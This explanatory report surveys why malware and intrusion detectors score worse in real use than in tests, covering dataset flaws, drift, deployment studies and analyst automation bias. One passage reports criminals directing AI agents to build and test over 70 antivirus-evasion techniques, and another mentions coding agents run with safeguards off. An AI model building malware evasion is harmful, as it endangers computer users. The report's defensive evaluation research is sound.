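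Apruzzese and colleagues also stress that a model is one part of a larger system. Facebook's spam filter has four layers, and the early ones, not all of which use machine learning, block bulk attempts. The filter does not respond immediately, so an attacker may never learn which change affected the result.

Apruzzese and colleagues also argue that research papers usually count an attacker's queries and leave out the attacker's time, which may be the larger expense. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used the fewest queries, 320, but was the last to submit. The third-place team used 608 and was the first to submit. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Of the 88 papers on attacks against machine learning that the group found at four leading security conferences, only three gave a cost in dollars.

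*A No-Defense Defense* (2026) repeats the conclusion and adds that outsiders can't see a deployed model's gradients. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews attacks that others had described as real and finds that academics carried out some of them without malicious intent.

The absence of known cases is limited evidence, however, because a successful evasion may leave nothing to report. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove their claim. Attackers also don't need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best ones, and EXE-Bench's attacks used only the detector's answers. The number of answers an attacker can get matters more. Facebook can delay or hide its verdicts, but anyone can install an antivirus product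 on a spare machine and test files against it repeatedly.

Criminals have begun to automate that work. *Hackers Used Claude To Engineer 70 Antivirus Evasion Tactics, Sophos Finds* describes a group that used AI agents to build and test more than 70 ways of getting malware past leading security products. One agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, set the rules, and others handled testing and documentation. The group claimed rising success in its records, but investigators at the security company Sophos found no evidence of this. The case still weakens the argument from cost, which depends on human time being expensive.

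## Why test scores overstate performance

Even without a determined attacker, a detector can do worse in real use than in tests, because a test can give it advantages it won't have later. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) describes ten common errors in research on machine learning for security and checks for them in 30 papers from the previous decade of the field's four leading conferences. Every paper had at least three. Data that didn't represent the real problem affected 90% of the papers at least partly, and 73% used information in training that a real detector wouldn't have had. The papers discussed such errors in only 22% of cases. Arp and colleagues, who called all 30 papers excellent contributions, chose them as representative examples and not at random, so the percentages are rough.

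Six errors do most to inflate the scores of threat detectors:

- Duplicates: copies of the same item occur in both the training data and the test data.
- Shortcuts: a feature separates the classes in the data set but has nothing to do with malice.
- Training on the future: the detector learns from items that are newer than the ones in its test.
- An unrealistic share of malware: the test contains far more malicious items than the detector would meet in use.
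- Tuning on the test data: researchers choose a threshold or a version of the model by looking at the test results.
- Flattering units: the score counts something other than the alerts an analyst would receive.

### Copies of the same program

Malware authors often release many versions of a program that differ by only a few bytes. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, the study that proposed S1Mal, started from BODMAS, a public collection of 57,293 malicious Windows files. The researchers removed 79.8% of the files as near-copies because they had the same executable sections as another file. That left 11,562 files, so each program appeared about five times on average in the original collection.

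If every program had exactly five copies and a tester randomly put 80% of all files in the training data, there would be a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.2⁴) that a test file had at least one of its other four copies there. A detector could then score very well by memorising files. The S1Mal study cites a finding by Kurlandski and colleagues that near-copies raised one model's score by up to 35.6 percentage points when the task was to name what malware does.

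Companies receive many copies of the same malware, so a test without copies may understate the share of malicious files that a detector catches. But signatures already catch many of those copies with very little computation, so a company considering a learned model needs to know how well it detects the malware that signatures miss.

### Shortcuts

Shortcuts usually arise because researchers collect benign and malicious samples from different places. AndroZoo, a large archive of Android apps, takes about 80% of its apps from Google Play, but about 70% of the apps that at least ten antivirus engines flag come from Chinese app stores. A researcher who draws on the archive without checking origins will therefore get benign apps mostly from Google Play and malware mostly from Chinese stores.

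Arp and colleagues measured the effect with 10,000 benign apps from Google Play and a classifier that used the features of DREBIN, a well-known Android detector. It caught 96.4% of 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores, but only 84.6% of 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. Some of the drop in detection may have occurred because Google screens apps, so the malware that gets through is probably harder to recognise. But one of the classifier's five strongest signs of a benign app was the address play.google.com, so it had evidently learned to recognise where apps came from.

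The S1Mal researchers looked for shortcuts before they trained anything. Their malware first appeared in 2019 and 2020, and their harmless files came mostly from software packages and installers collected on a clean machine. The year of compilation alone reached an AUC of 0.83, and the name of the build tools reached 0.78 to 0.80. A model could have looked like a fair malware detector without learning anything about malware. The researchers removed both details, along with library names, build paths and other traces of each collection. The descriptions still differed in length, averaging 6,229 tokens for harmless programs and 4,385 for malware in a trial run.

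In network traffic, a machine's address can be a shortcut. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut in Generalization*, tested models that sort encrypted connections by type without reading their contents. They varied the share of source addresses that occurred in both the training and the test data. Raising that share from none to all increased accuracy by 32 to 33 points, but by only about 8 points when they hid addresses, ports and similar identifiers from the models. The remaining gain was presumably due to other traits that also identify a machine.

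A stricter test put all connections started by the same machine on the same side of the train-test split. The F1 score of YaTC, a leading model, fell from 99.1 to 75.2 on one data set and from 78.3 to 23.2 on another.

It is hard to tell which features a model depends on. When Yu and colleagues blanked out the addresses only in the test data, YaTC and a similar model lost 11 to 13 points. Both models regained nearly all of this when the researchers blanked out the addresses in the training data too. The models could do without addresses, and most of the loss came from testing them on a kind of input that was not in their training data.

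Whether a feature is a shortcut also depends on how it will be used. An attacker's current address is useful in this week's blocklist, but a model meant to recognise new attacks shouldn't rely on it. Other features stop working. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) gives the example of timestamps in network connections, which may identify a mobile app in one data set but fail once devices randomise them.

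### Training on the future, with too much malware

The usual way to test a detector is to shuffle all the data and set some aside. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, showed how much this flatters detectors of Android malware, using 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. They proposed three rules for a fair test:

1. Every item in the training data is older than every item in the test data.
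2. Within each test period, the benign and malicious items come from the same dates. Otherwise a detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by functions that only later versions of Android offer.
3. The share of malware in the test matches the share in real use. For Android apps, they settled on 10%, based on estimates from 6% to 18.8%.

They applied the rules to DREBIN and to MaMaDroid, which models the order in which an app calls Android's functions. This table shows their F1 scores under four set-ups. In each, the training and test data have the same share of malware.

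| Test set-up | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, 90% malware | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Shuffled, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–16, 90% malware | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–16, 10% malware | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Both detectors seem to age well in the third row because the high share of malware hides the ageing visible in the last row. That share is 90%, the same as in Edris's synthetic test, where flagging everything would score an F1 of 0.95. MaMaDroid's published F1 of up to 0.99 came from a shuffled test with 86% malware, where flagging everything would have scored 0.92.

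Language models can also be trained on information from after the test period, which is harder to notice. S1Mal's test malware dates from 2020, but its underlying language model came out in September 2026, so the model's training data may have included reports about the test files. To check, the researchers removed the quoted text and section names from the descriptions of another set of malware. The AUC of the classifier on the model's internal representation fell only from 0.947 to 0.941. With the quoted text alone, it was 0.65. Recall of known malware probably contributed little, but only a test on malware newer than the model could settle the question.

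### Tuning on the test data

A detector's threshold is the easiest thing to tune on the test data. Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues avoided this in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (August 2026) by setting every learned model's threshold from benign data recorded before the test. On the THEIA data set, their own network, Theseus, had an F1 of 0.25. Lowering its threshold to 60% of its original value would have raised the F1 to 0.62. They present the higher figure only as a sensitivity check because they found the better threshold by looking at the test results, but a less careful paper could have reported 0.62 as the result for the same model.

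The choice of checkpoint can matter as much. A neural network changes with every pass through its training data, so researchers save copies during training, called checkpoints, and pick one. Moon and colleagues found in their September 2026 audit of provenance-graph detectors that four of nine used the test labels directly to choose a checkpoint, a threshold or a trained model.

Moon and colleagues measured the effect by training two of these detectors, Orthrus and Velox, 40 times each on two data sets, CADETS and THEIA, and keeping seven checkpoints from each run. They scored the detectors by attack detection precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and summarises how many attacks a detector detects at each level of precision. An attack counts as detected if it triggers at least one correct alert.

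| Detector and data set | Checkpoint with the best test score | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Orthrus, CADETS | 0.526 | 0.280 |
| Velox, CADETS | 0.334 | 0.179 |
| Orthrus, THEIA | 0.565 | 0.274 |
| Velox, THEIA | 0.755 | 0.423 |

Most of the difference was luck. When Moon and colleagues chose each run's checkpoint by the average results of the other 39 runs, the scores came out within 0.04 of those for the last checkpoint. If one early checkpoint had been better in most runs, this method would have produced a larger gain. Taking the highest of seven noisy scores produces a high number even if no checkpoint is really better. The effect in these four cases was unusually large. Across 30 combinations of detector and data set, the score fell in 26 when the test labels were not used for selection, but the median drop was only 0.03.

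### What counts as a detection

A provenance graph can contain hundreds of thousands of processes, files and connections, but an attack touches only a few of them. Some published scores count alerts near an attacked item as correct, as ThreaTrace's did in the example described earlier. The audit by Moon and colleagues shows that the score also depends on which items count as part of the attack. Both rows use the same 994 ThreaTrace alarms.

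| Items labelled as part of the attack | Precision, exact hits only | Precision, credit within two steps |
|---|---|---|
| ThreaTrace's list (12,852 items) | 0.7% | 93.8% |
| Orthrus's list (46 items) | 0.9% | 3.7% |

When the scoring rule gives credit for neighbours, a long list of labelled items greatly raises the score, because one alarm can count as many detections. The rule also drops false alarms within two steps of a labelled item. Even so, 843 of the 994 alarms remained false alarms under ThreaTrace's own list, so about 85% were more than two steps from any labelled item. Precision may therefore mean different things in two papers that use the same data set.

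A strict count can also overstate a detector's performance if it measures the wrong task. On CADETS, Guerra and colleagues found that Velox had a precision of 0.88 and an F1 of 0.007. Most of its alerts were right, but it found well under 1% of the processes in the attacks. That may be enough to start an investigation, but it is of little help to an analyst who has to work out what the intruder did.

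Researchers also raise scores by leaving out hard items. Pendlebury and colleagues excluded apps that only one to three antivirus engines had flagged, about 13% of the archive. Arp and colleagues warn against removing items with uncertain labels from the test data, because a detector in real use has to classify them too.

### Wrong labels in network data

Labeling errors can raise or lower a test score. CICIDS2017, one of the most widely used data sets for network intrusion detection, records five days of simulated office traffic and staged attacks. Each entry is a flow, the packets that belong to one connection. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021) re-examined the original recordings and found errors at almost every stage of the data set's creation.

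The software that split the recorded traffic into flows ended a flow as soon as one side signaled that it had finished sending. A connection ends only when both sides have finished, so the last few packets became separate flows with no useful content. These fragments made up 25.9% of the data set, and each had the same label as the connection it came from.

The creators of the data set labelled traffic by address and time alone. Any connection from an attacking machine to its victim during the attack counted as malicious, including connections that failed or carried no data. One of the attack tools was supposed to keep connections to a web server open until the server ran out of capacity, but it sent the server instructions to close them.

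Engelen and colleagues rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the data, and detection scores went up. The errors had made the task harder, because no model can learn to tell an empty fragment labelled "attack" from an identical one labelled "benign". Later work found more problems. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* describes flaws in the labelling and the packet capture. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* reports many previously undocumented errors in CICIDS2017 and its 2018 successor. The 2025 survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* also reports duplicated packets and inconsistent timestamps.

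Researchers still use the data set, but some now clean it first. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (November 2026) starts from the corrected version and removes exact duplicates and identical flows with conflicting labels. But at least a quarter of its test flows are attacks, so its results can't show what precision a detector would have on a real network.

### Concept drift

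A test with none of these errors would still go out of date, because harmless and malicious files both keep changing, even when no attacker targets the detector. The share of files that are malicious also changes, and a model usually gets worse if nobody retrains it.

Pendlebury and colleagues measure the decline with a score called area under time (AUT). The tester divides the test data into N equal periods, usually months, and calculates a measure f, such as F1, for each one. The AUT is the average of the values halfway between neighbouring periods:

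AUT(f, N) = 1 / (N − 1) × Σ (f(k) + f(k + 1)) / 2, for k from 1 to N − 1

If a detector's F1 is 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 in four successive months, its AUT is (0.85 + 0.70 + 0.55) / 3, or 0.70 out of a possible 1.

The realistic F1 values for DREBIN and MaMaDroid, 0.58 and 0.32, are areas under time (AUT) over 24 months. A neural network that used DREBIN's features reached 0.64. It did worse than DREBIN in the first few months and better later, which a single number can't show, so a company that retrains every quarter might reasonably prefer DREBIN. Ponte and colleagues also object that the AUT gives a month with 50 files as much weight as a month with 5,000, so their EXE-Bench benchmark weights each period by its number of files.

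Windows malware seems to drift slowly over short periods. For *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) collected 3.2 million files, mostly Windows programs, over 64 weeks. They trained boosted trees on the first 52 weeks and tested them on the last 12. The trees caught 94.48% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%, and the researchers concluded that their features resist small changes over time.

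Two features of the data set help explain this good result. Joyce and colleagues removed near-copies only within each week, so a test file could still have a near-copy in the training data. The test set also contained very little new malware. Only 2,709 of its 303,000 malicious files came from the 75 sizeable families missing from the training data, so a detector that missed all of those files would have lost less than one percentage point.

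When Joyce and colleagues tested the trees on those new families alone, together with all the benign test files, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.90, compared with 0.997 on the ordinary test set. This area is an average of precision over all levels of recall, so it depends on the base rate. Malware made up half of the ordinary test set but only 0.9% of the other, and that lower share would have reduced the score even if the new families had been no harder to detect. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much the new families reduced the trees' performance.

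The evidence from a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files is stronger. No antivirus engine on VirusTotal flagged these files at first, though at least five did later. On this set, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.57, even though the base rate, 2%, was higher than in the test on new families. The ordinary AUC, which doesn't depend on the base rate, also fell, from 0.997 to 0.954. These are the files for which a company would want something better than existing products, but results on them barely affect the average over all malware.

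### Change over time or change of source

S1Mal's results on malware outside its training data seem contradictory. Its detection rate held steady over nine months of later malware, with an AUT of 0.93, but at the same threshold it caught only 54.75% of the malware from SOREL-20M.

The nine-month test used later malware from the same source. It is good evidence that S1Mal detects later malware of the kind that BODMAS collects, but it doesn't show whether false alarms increased, because the benign files had no reliable dates. For example, if an update to a popular program had set off the detector in June, the result would not show it.

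The SOREL-20M test changed both the source and the date of the files. They were older than most of the training malware, so S1Mal's drop can't be the usual decline on newer malware. But a detector can also do worse on older files. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained DREBIN on newer apps and tested it on older ones, its F1 was 0.76, compared with 0.91 on shuffled data and 0.58 when it was trained on older apps and tested on newer ones. The change of source was probably the main reason for S1Mal's drop, but the test can't show how much of it was due to age.

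Separating the effects of source and time would require malware from two collections covering the same months. A drop between collections in the same month would then be due to source, and a drop between months within one collection would be due to time. EXE-Bench's scores for later years also don't separate the two effects.

The S1Mal researchers recommend setting a new threshold for each new source. This would help less than it seems, because they had set the original threshold using benign files, which were the same kind in both tests. A lower threshold would catch more of the SOREL-20M malware but would also raise the false positive rate above 1%. The AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.945, so the detector itself was worse at telling SOREL-20M malware from benign files.

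### What retraining and late labels cost

Retraining on newer data is the obvious remedy for drift, but someone has to label that data. Pendlebury and colleagues simulated monthly retraining over the 24 test months. In the versions that needed less labelling, people labelled only the apps that the detector was least sure about.

| Share of new apps labelled | Apps labelled in 24 months | DREBIN, AUT | MaMaDroid, AUT |
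|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

The first few hundred labels bring more than half of DREBIN's total gain. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company could label 80 files a day by hand. At that rate, labelling 709 apps would take about nine days, and labelling all 71,988 would take 900 days, longer than the 24 months over which the apps arrived. Retraining with every label still didn't restore the score of 0.91 from the shuffled test. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the study, concludes that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

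A detector can also leave an app unclassified when its confidence is low. This raised DREBIN's AUT to 0.72 without any new labels, but left 10,283 apps in quarantine for people to check. MaMaDroid quarantined 3,595 apps, and its AUT got worse.

These simulations optimistically assume that correct labels arrive at once. Most researchers take their labels from antivirus engines, whose verdicts change as vendors learn about new threats. Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that verdicts on Android apps become stable only after about a year. Joyce and colleagues waited at least 90 days before they collected the final verdicts for EMBER2024. A company that waited that long would always be running a detector whose newest training files were three months old. If it didn't wait, it would train the detector on some new malware labeled as harmless, including malware that every product missed at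 first, which is the most valuable to learn from.

EMBER2024 keeps its files in strict time order, but its training labels still include a small amount of information from the future. The last training files arrived the day before the test period began, and their final labels came more than 90 days later, after the test period was over. A real detector could not have had those labels at the start of the test period. The effect on test scores is probably small over all files, because existing products recognise most malware early, and larger for evasive files.

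### Whether simplified tests still rank methods correctly

Simplified tests can still identify the best method if they inflate every score by a similar amount, but the evidence on whether they do is mixed.

Some rankings stay the same under stricter testing. Orthrus beat Velox on CADETS and lost to it on THEIA, whether or not Moon and colleagues used the test labels to choose checkpoints. DREBIN beat MaMaDroid at 10% malware in both the shuffled and the realistic test.

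The ranking of detectors can change with the test. MaMaDroid had the highest published score of the three Android detectors that Pendlebury and colleagues compared, but it was the weakest in the realistic test. S1Mal beat a simple classifier trained on extracted facts by about five points on the malware from BODMAS, but lost to it by almost twelve on SOREL-20M. In one shuffled traffic test, YaTC's F1 was 28 points higher than that of a simple linear classifier. When the test data contained only unfamiliar machines, that lead fell to four points, and YaTC's lead over another neural network, NetMamba, disappeared.

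The ranking of detectors seems to hold when an error helps them all about equally, as when each one gets the best of seven checkpoints, but it changes when some can exploit the error better than others. A large neural network can memorise traits of individual machines that a small classifier can't use, which favours the complex models that researchers usually propose. The same thing happened in the log tests described earlier, where the simplest classifier moved from fifth place to first once repeated sessions no longer appeared in both the training and test data. A simplified test is therefore more useful for discarding methods that fail even with help than for choosing among those that succeed.

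Some data sets contain too little information to rank methods. CADETS has nearly 225,000 processes but only 130 different command lines, so a sophisticated model has hardly anything to learn from. Guerra and colleagues compared Theseus and three published detectors with a plain allowlist, which flags any process whose program name or path did not occur in the training data. The allowlist had the highest F1 on all four of their main data sets, partly because the threshold rule for the learned models was cautious. Theseus would have won on THEIA with a lower threshold. But the allowlist's F1 scores were only 0.27, 0.11, 0.02 and 0.01, so a company that chose the top-ranked method would still have a detector that missed most of the attack or raised mostly false alarms.

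## What happens when detectors meet real machines and analysts

Few people outside security companies can test a detector on data from real users' computers, because software on those computers has to record it. Kaya and colleagues ran such a test with data that an anti-malware vendor recorded between January and July 2018. The data contains about a million traces of 26,000 Windows programs, from machines in over 100 countries. Only about 900 of the programs were malicious, but each of those had got past the vendor's defences and infected a user's computer.

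For comparison, the researchers collected sandbox traces of about 110,000 malicious and 40,000 benign programs from the same period. They trained three published types of model on programs first seen before April 2018 and tested the models on later programs. The simplest type, which counts short runs of actions in a trace, did best on customers' machines. This table shows how much malware it caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

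| Trained on | Tested on | Malware caught |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox A | Sandbox A | 93.2% |
| Sandbox A | Sandbox B | 63.5% |
| Sandbox A | Sandbox A, with the mix of malware found on customers' machines | 63.2% |
| Sandbox A | Customers' machines | 16.7% |
| Customers' machines | Customers' machines | 49.5% |

The headline figure of 95% comes from versions of the model that the researchers chose for their sandbox results. For the table, they chose the versions that did best on customers' machines. They had too little real malware to set some aside for this choice, so they used the test data itself, which makes the figures in the last two rows somewhat too high. The versions that did best in sandbox A caught only 11.2% and 43.5%. The test on customers' machines also had only about 400 malicious programs, so chance alone could move the 49.5% by about five points either way.

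### Why detection fell

Part of the drop occurs because the detector gets only the harder files that earlier stages of the product could not decide. To measure this, Kaya and colleagues resampled the sandbox test so that each malware family was as common as on customers' machines. Detection fell from 93.2% to 63.2%, although the sandbox was the same.

Much of the harder malware was "generic", meaning antivirus engines flag it but nobody can assign it to a known family. Generic malware made up 23.8% of the malicious programs on customers' machines and 4.8% of those in the sandbox test. Even in the sandbox, the model caught only 38.4% of it.

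Researchers often discard files on which antivirus engines disagree. Doing so here would have raised the 49.5% to 66.9%, but would have removed over a quarter of the programs the vendor's detector had to classify.

Most of the remaining fall, from 63.2% to 16.7%, probably comes from differences between a sandbox and a real computer. Kaya and colleagues compared traces with a measure that is near 0 for identical traces and near 1 for unrelated ones. Traces of the WannaCry ransomware differed by 0.16 on average within sandbox A, by 0.44 between customers' machines, and by 0.67 between the sandbox and customers' machines. For the web browser Opera, the three figures were 0.05, 0.69 and 0.70.

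Some programs behave differently because a sandbox has no user. The launcher for the game Roblox starts a game when someone clicks on it, and neither sandbox recorded this. Malware that recognises a sandbox often deliberately stops at once and leaves a very short trace, so the model learned to treat short traces as malicious. But on customers' machines, short traces were no more likely to come from malware than long ones.

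The model also learned shortcuts from the software installed in the sandboxes. A file name linked to Spotify appeared in 3.0% of the programs recorded in sandbox B, all of them malicious. On customers' machines it appeared in 0.2% of programs, none malicious. The researchers found more than 100 such traces of the sandboxes' set-up.

Training on customers' machines avoids these shortcuts, which explains why it recovered about 33 points. That model still caught a smaller share of malware (49.5%) than the sandbox model caught on the matched mix (63.2%). One reason is that the same program behaves differently on different customers' machines. Another is that the benign programs were also harder to classify, and the resampling had changed only the malware.

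### What the remedies gained

Kaya and colleagues tried several remedies and kept the ones that helped. Each row of this table adds a remedy to those in the rows above.

| Remedy | Trained in sandbox | Trained on customers' machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 49.5% |
| Training malware in the proportions that the vendor sees | 20.0% | – |
| Partial labels for disputed files | – | 50.6% |
| Penalty for treating two traces of one program differently | 21.6% | 51.8% |

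A partial label reflects how many antivirus engines flagged a file, on a scale from 0 (benign) to 1 (malicious). Under the researchers' formula, a file that ten engines flag gets about 0.59, and a file that 20 or more flag gets 1.

Other remedies failed. Giving every malware family equal weight in training lowered detection slightly, to 15.9%. Letting the detector refuse to judge unfamiliar traces raised the detection rate among the traces it judged but lowered it overall. At the setting that refused 15% of ordinary sandbox traces, the detector also refused 68% of malware traces from customers' machines. It caught 25.6% of the remaining malware traces, or about 8% of the total.

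More data from real machines may help more than any of these methods. Detection rose from 35% with a quarter of the training data to 41% with half and 46% with all of it. The full set had only about 500 malicious programs, and a vendor could collect far more. Kaya and colleagues doubt that more data would close the gap with sandbox results, because the programs would still be hard to detect and their behaviour would still vary.

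A product can catch most malware even if its last stage is weak. If signatures and static models stopped 95% of all malware and the behavioural model caught 49% of the rest, the product would catch about 97.5%. But the remaining 2.5% would run on someone's computer. The models also classified complete traces, so they would have detected ransomware only after it had finished. Classifying it earlier would mean relying on less evidence.

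The data are from 2018 and the models are older designs, so the exact percentages could well be different today. But the main causes don't depend on the year, since a sandbox still has no user and the last stage still gets the hardest files.

### Graph detectors at Tencent

Xiao and colleagues found a similar gap in detectors that work on provenance graphs. They timed five of these detectors on data from Tencent's customers and also measured each one's AUC, which this table shows.

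| Detector | Trained on the test machine | Trained on another machine | Trained on Linux | Mining attack | Data theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Flash | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Orthrus | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Kairos | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Nodlink | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Average | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

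The first three columns use the same test, a Windows sandbox in which the researchers installed a backdoor. Training on a real user's Windows computer instead of the sandbox lowered the average AUC by 26.77 points on a 100-point scale. Training on a Linux machine lowered it by 38.03 points.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look because each comes from one pair of machines and one attack. Changing the operating system doesn't always hurt, since the average AUC rose from 0.51 to 0.64 when the researchers trained on Windows and tested on Linux. They think this happened because the Windows data were more varied and covered normal activity more fully.

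Besides unfamiliarity, a more worrying explanation for the result on another machine is that the real user's computer made network connections and downloaded files, as the attacker did. Training on this real activity made the attack look more normal. Attacks are therefore easier to distinguish from normal activity when a detector is trained on a quiet test machine than when it is in real use.

The last two columns come from real attacks. In the mining attack, intruders used a weak database password to take over more than 2,000 cloud servers and mine cryptocurrency on them. They downloaded their software through the anonymity network Tor and encoded their commands to disguise them. Nodlink, which judges processes partly by the text of their commands, caught 86% of the malicious processes because the encoded commands were unusual, but it also raised about 39,800 false alarms on one server.

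In the data theft, the attacker was inside before anyone installed a detector, so the training data contained the attack. Nodlink still caught about 11 of the 12 malicious processes, because the attacker's activity was rare compared with normal work. The other four detectors did about as well as guessing.

Orthrus raised very few false alarms but caught very little. In the mining attack, which involved more than 31,000 malicious items, it averaged nine correct alarms and nine false ones per run over ten runs. Nine correct alarms could be enough to start an investigation, but in the one run that the researchers broke down by program, all six alarms were false.

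### Activity that changes every day

Xiao and colleagues also chose a Windows computer on which new programs, commands and addresses appeared every day. They trained the detectors on one day of its activity and tested them on the following week, which contained no attack. Magic, Flash and Nodlink each wrongly flagged more than 23% of the items they judged. Kairos wrongly flagged fewer than 12%, and Orthrus fewer than 1%.

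The false alarms had three causes. The first was activity that appeared only rarely in the training data, which caused about half of the false alarms from Magic and Flash. For example, one Windows process ran more than 2,000 scripts that collected hardware information. The second was new activity, as when the user downloaded many images during an online meeting. The third was a change in names, such as a new file name or address, which caused most of Nodlink's false alarms.

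Public test data contain much less unfamiliar activity than real computers do. In one widely used collection, more than 96% of processes had under 20% new log entries. On a real computer, only about 65% of processes did, and in about a fifth of processes every entry was new.

To reduce false alarms, the researchers grouped processes that behave alike and treated any group of more than 20 processes as harmless. This cut Nodlink's false positive rate from about 25% to about 10%. There were about a third as many groups as false alarms, so an analyst who checked one process per group would have about two thirds less work.

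However, they tested the remedy only on Nodlink and left the problem of still detecting real attacks to future research. The rule could hide a repetitive attack. In the mining attack, Nodlink's 27,329 correct alarms came from only 112 distinct programs and files, so many of the malicious processes probably behaved alike and would have formed large groups. Merging repeated alarms without discarding any would be safer. The 39,817 false alarms in the same run came from only 321 programs and files, so an analyst would have 433 programs and files to check in total instead of about 67,000 alarms.

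### Project Ire on easy and hard files

Microsoft's Project Ire, announced in August 2025, uses a language model to investigate hard-to-classify files with reverse-engineering tools, as a human expert would, and then judge whether they are malicious. According to Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, the system reached a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.83 on public collections of Windows drivers, the programs that let Windows control hardware. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the system wrongly flagged 2% of the benign drivers.

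Microsoft then tried it on nearly 4,000 files that its automated systems had not classified and that were waiting for an expert. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports a precision of 0.89, a recall of 0.26 and a false positive rate of 4% on these files. Nearly nine in ten of the files the detector flagged were malicious, but it missed about three quarters of the malware. The Hacker News confused precision with recall when it described the result as nearly nine in ten malicious files classified correctly.

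The three published figures are consistent only if malware made up a little over half of the files. If one file in 100 were malicious, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 6%.

Project Ire could still be useful at that stage. The files were already waiting for an expert, and on these figures it would have correctly flagged about 570 malicious ones and wrongly flagged roughly 70 others. A company would need people or another detector for the rest. The figures are more than a year old, and language models have improved greatly since then.

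### Legitimate software that looks malicious

Low false positive rates are also hard to achieve on the files that reach the last stage. In Kaya and colleagues' test on customers' machines, Microsoft was the most common publisher of benign programs, and almost all of its files were updates to Windows Defender, its antivirus product. These updates make sensitive changes to a computer, and other anti-malware products have reportedly flagged them. The model trained on customers' machines gave them an average score about 2.5 times that of a typical benign trace. When they were the only benign files in the test, the model's AUC fell from 87.5% to 62.6%. The sandbox test contained only two such files.

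One product's mistake can also spread to others through training labels. Kaya and colleagues' procedure labelled six of the 19 Roblox programs in the training data as malware because more than five antivirus engines on VirusTotal had flagged them. None of the 29 Roblox programs in the later test data had that label, but the model still gave their traces an average score of 40%. Many detectors learn from the same engines, so several products could wrongly flag the same program.

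The damage from one wrong verdict depends on how many machines have the file. Microsoft says Defender scans more than a billion devices a month. If one in 1,000 of those devices had a file that Defender wrongly blocked, more than a million computers would lose it. A vendor therefore needs much stronger evidence to block a file automatically than to send an alert. Microsoft says that for one piece of malware from an advanced hacking group, Project Ire built a case strong enough to justify automatic blocking before any other reverse engineer at the company, human or machine.

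AI tools are a new source of legitimate activity that looks suspicious. Coding agents open command shells, read stored passwords, download packages and set up network tunnels, much as intruders do. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), based on a security company's own alert data, attributes about 73,000 of 16.9 million alerts (0.43%) to AI tools. The monthly number of these alerts grew nearly eightfold between February and June 2026.

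The article classifies 94.1% of these alerts as noise and 5.8% as real risks, such as a coding agent running with its safeguards off. Only 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, were real attacks. The figures come from a company with a product to sell, and other companies may use AI tools differently. But a detector trained before its users adopted coding agents would probably treat much of the agents' activity as an anomaly.

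### Analysts who can see the AI's verdict

Someone has to decide what to do about each alert, and analysts increasingly do so with an AI's verdict in front of them. The best evidence on how this affects them comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), a Microsoft study of the company's own product. In the study, 167 professional analysts each judged 25 e-mails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious.

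One group worked without the agent. Another saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each e-mail, with the e-mails the agent considered malicious listed first. A third got the same order without knowing that an AI had chosen it.

The agent had made no mistakes on the original e-mails, so Bono created mistakes by attaching a wrong verdict and a plausible explanation to some of them. Each queue included one malicious e-mail labeled safe and one harmless e-mail labeled malicious.

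| E-mail and agent's verdict | Analysts who saw the verdict | Analysts without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent right: analyst agreed | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, agent right: analyst agreed | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, agent wrong: analyst made the same mistake | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, agent wrong: analyst missed the attack | 46% | 17% |

The last row means that about 26 of 56 analysts missed the attack after the agent had called it safe, compared with about 9 of 52 without the agent. In October 2026, the Russian-language article *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга* (Antipov, 2026) reported that analysts missed three times as many attacks when an AI had told them "safe". Its source is probably Bono's trial, since the figures there give a ratio of 2.7.

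Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system and discount evidence that contradicts it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it in aviation and medical diagnosis, and notes that its strength varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable for errors.

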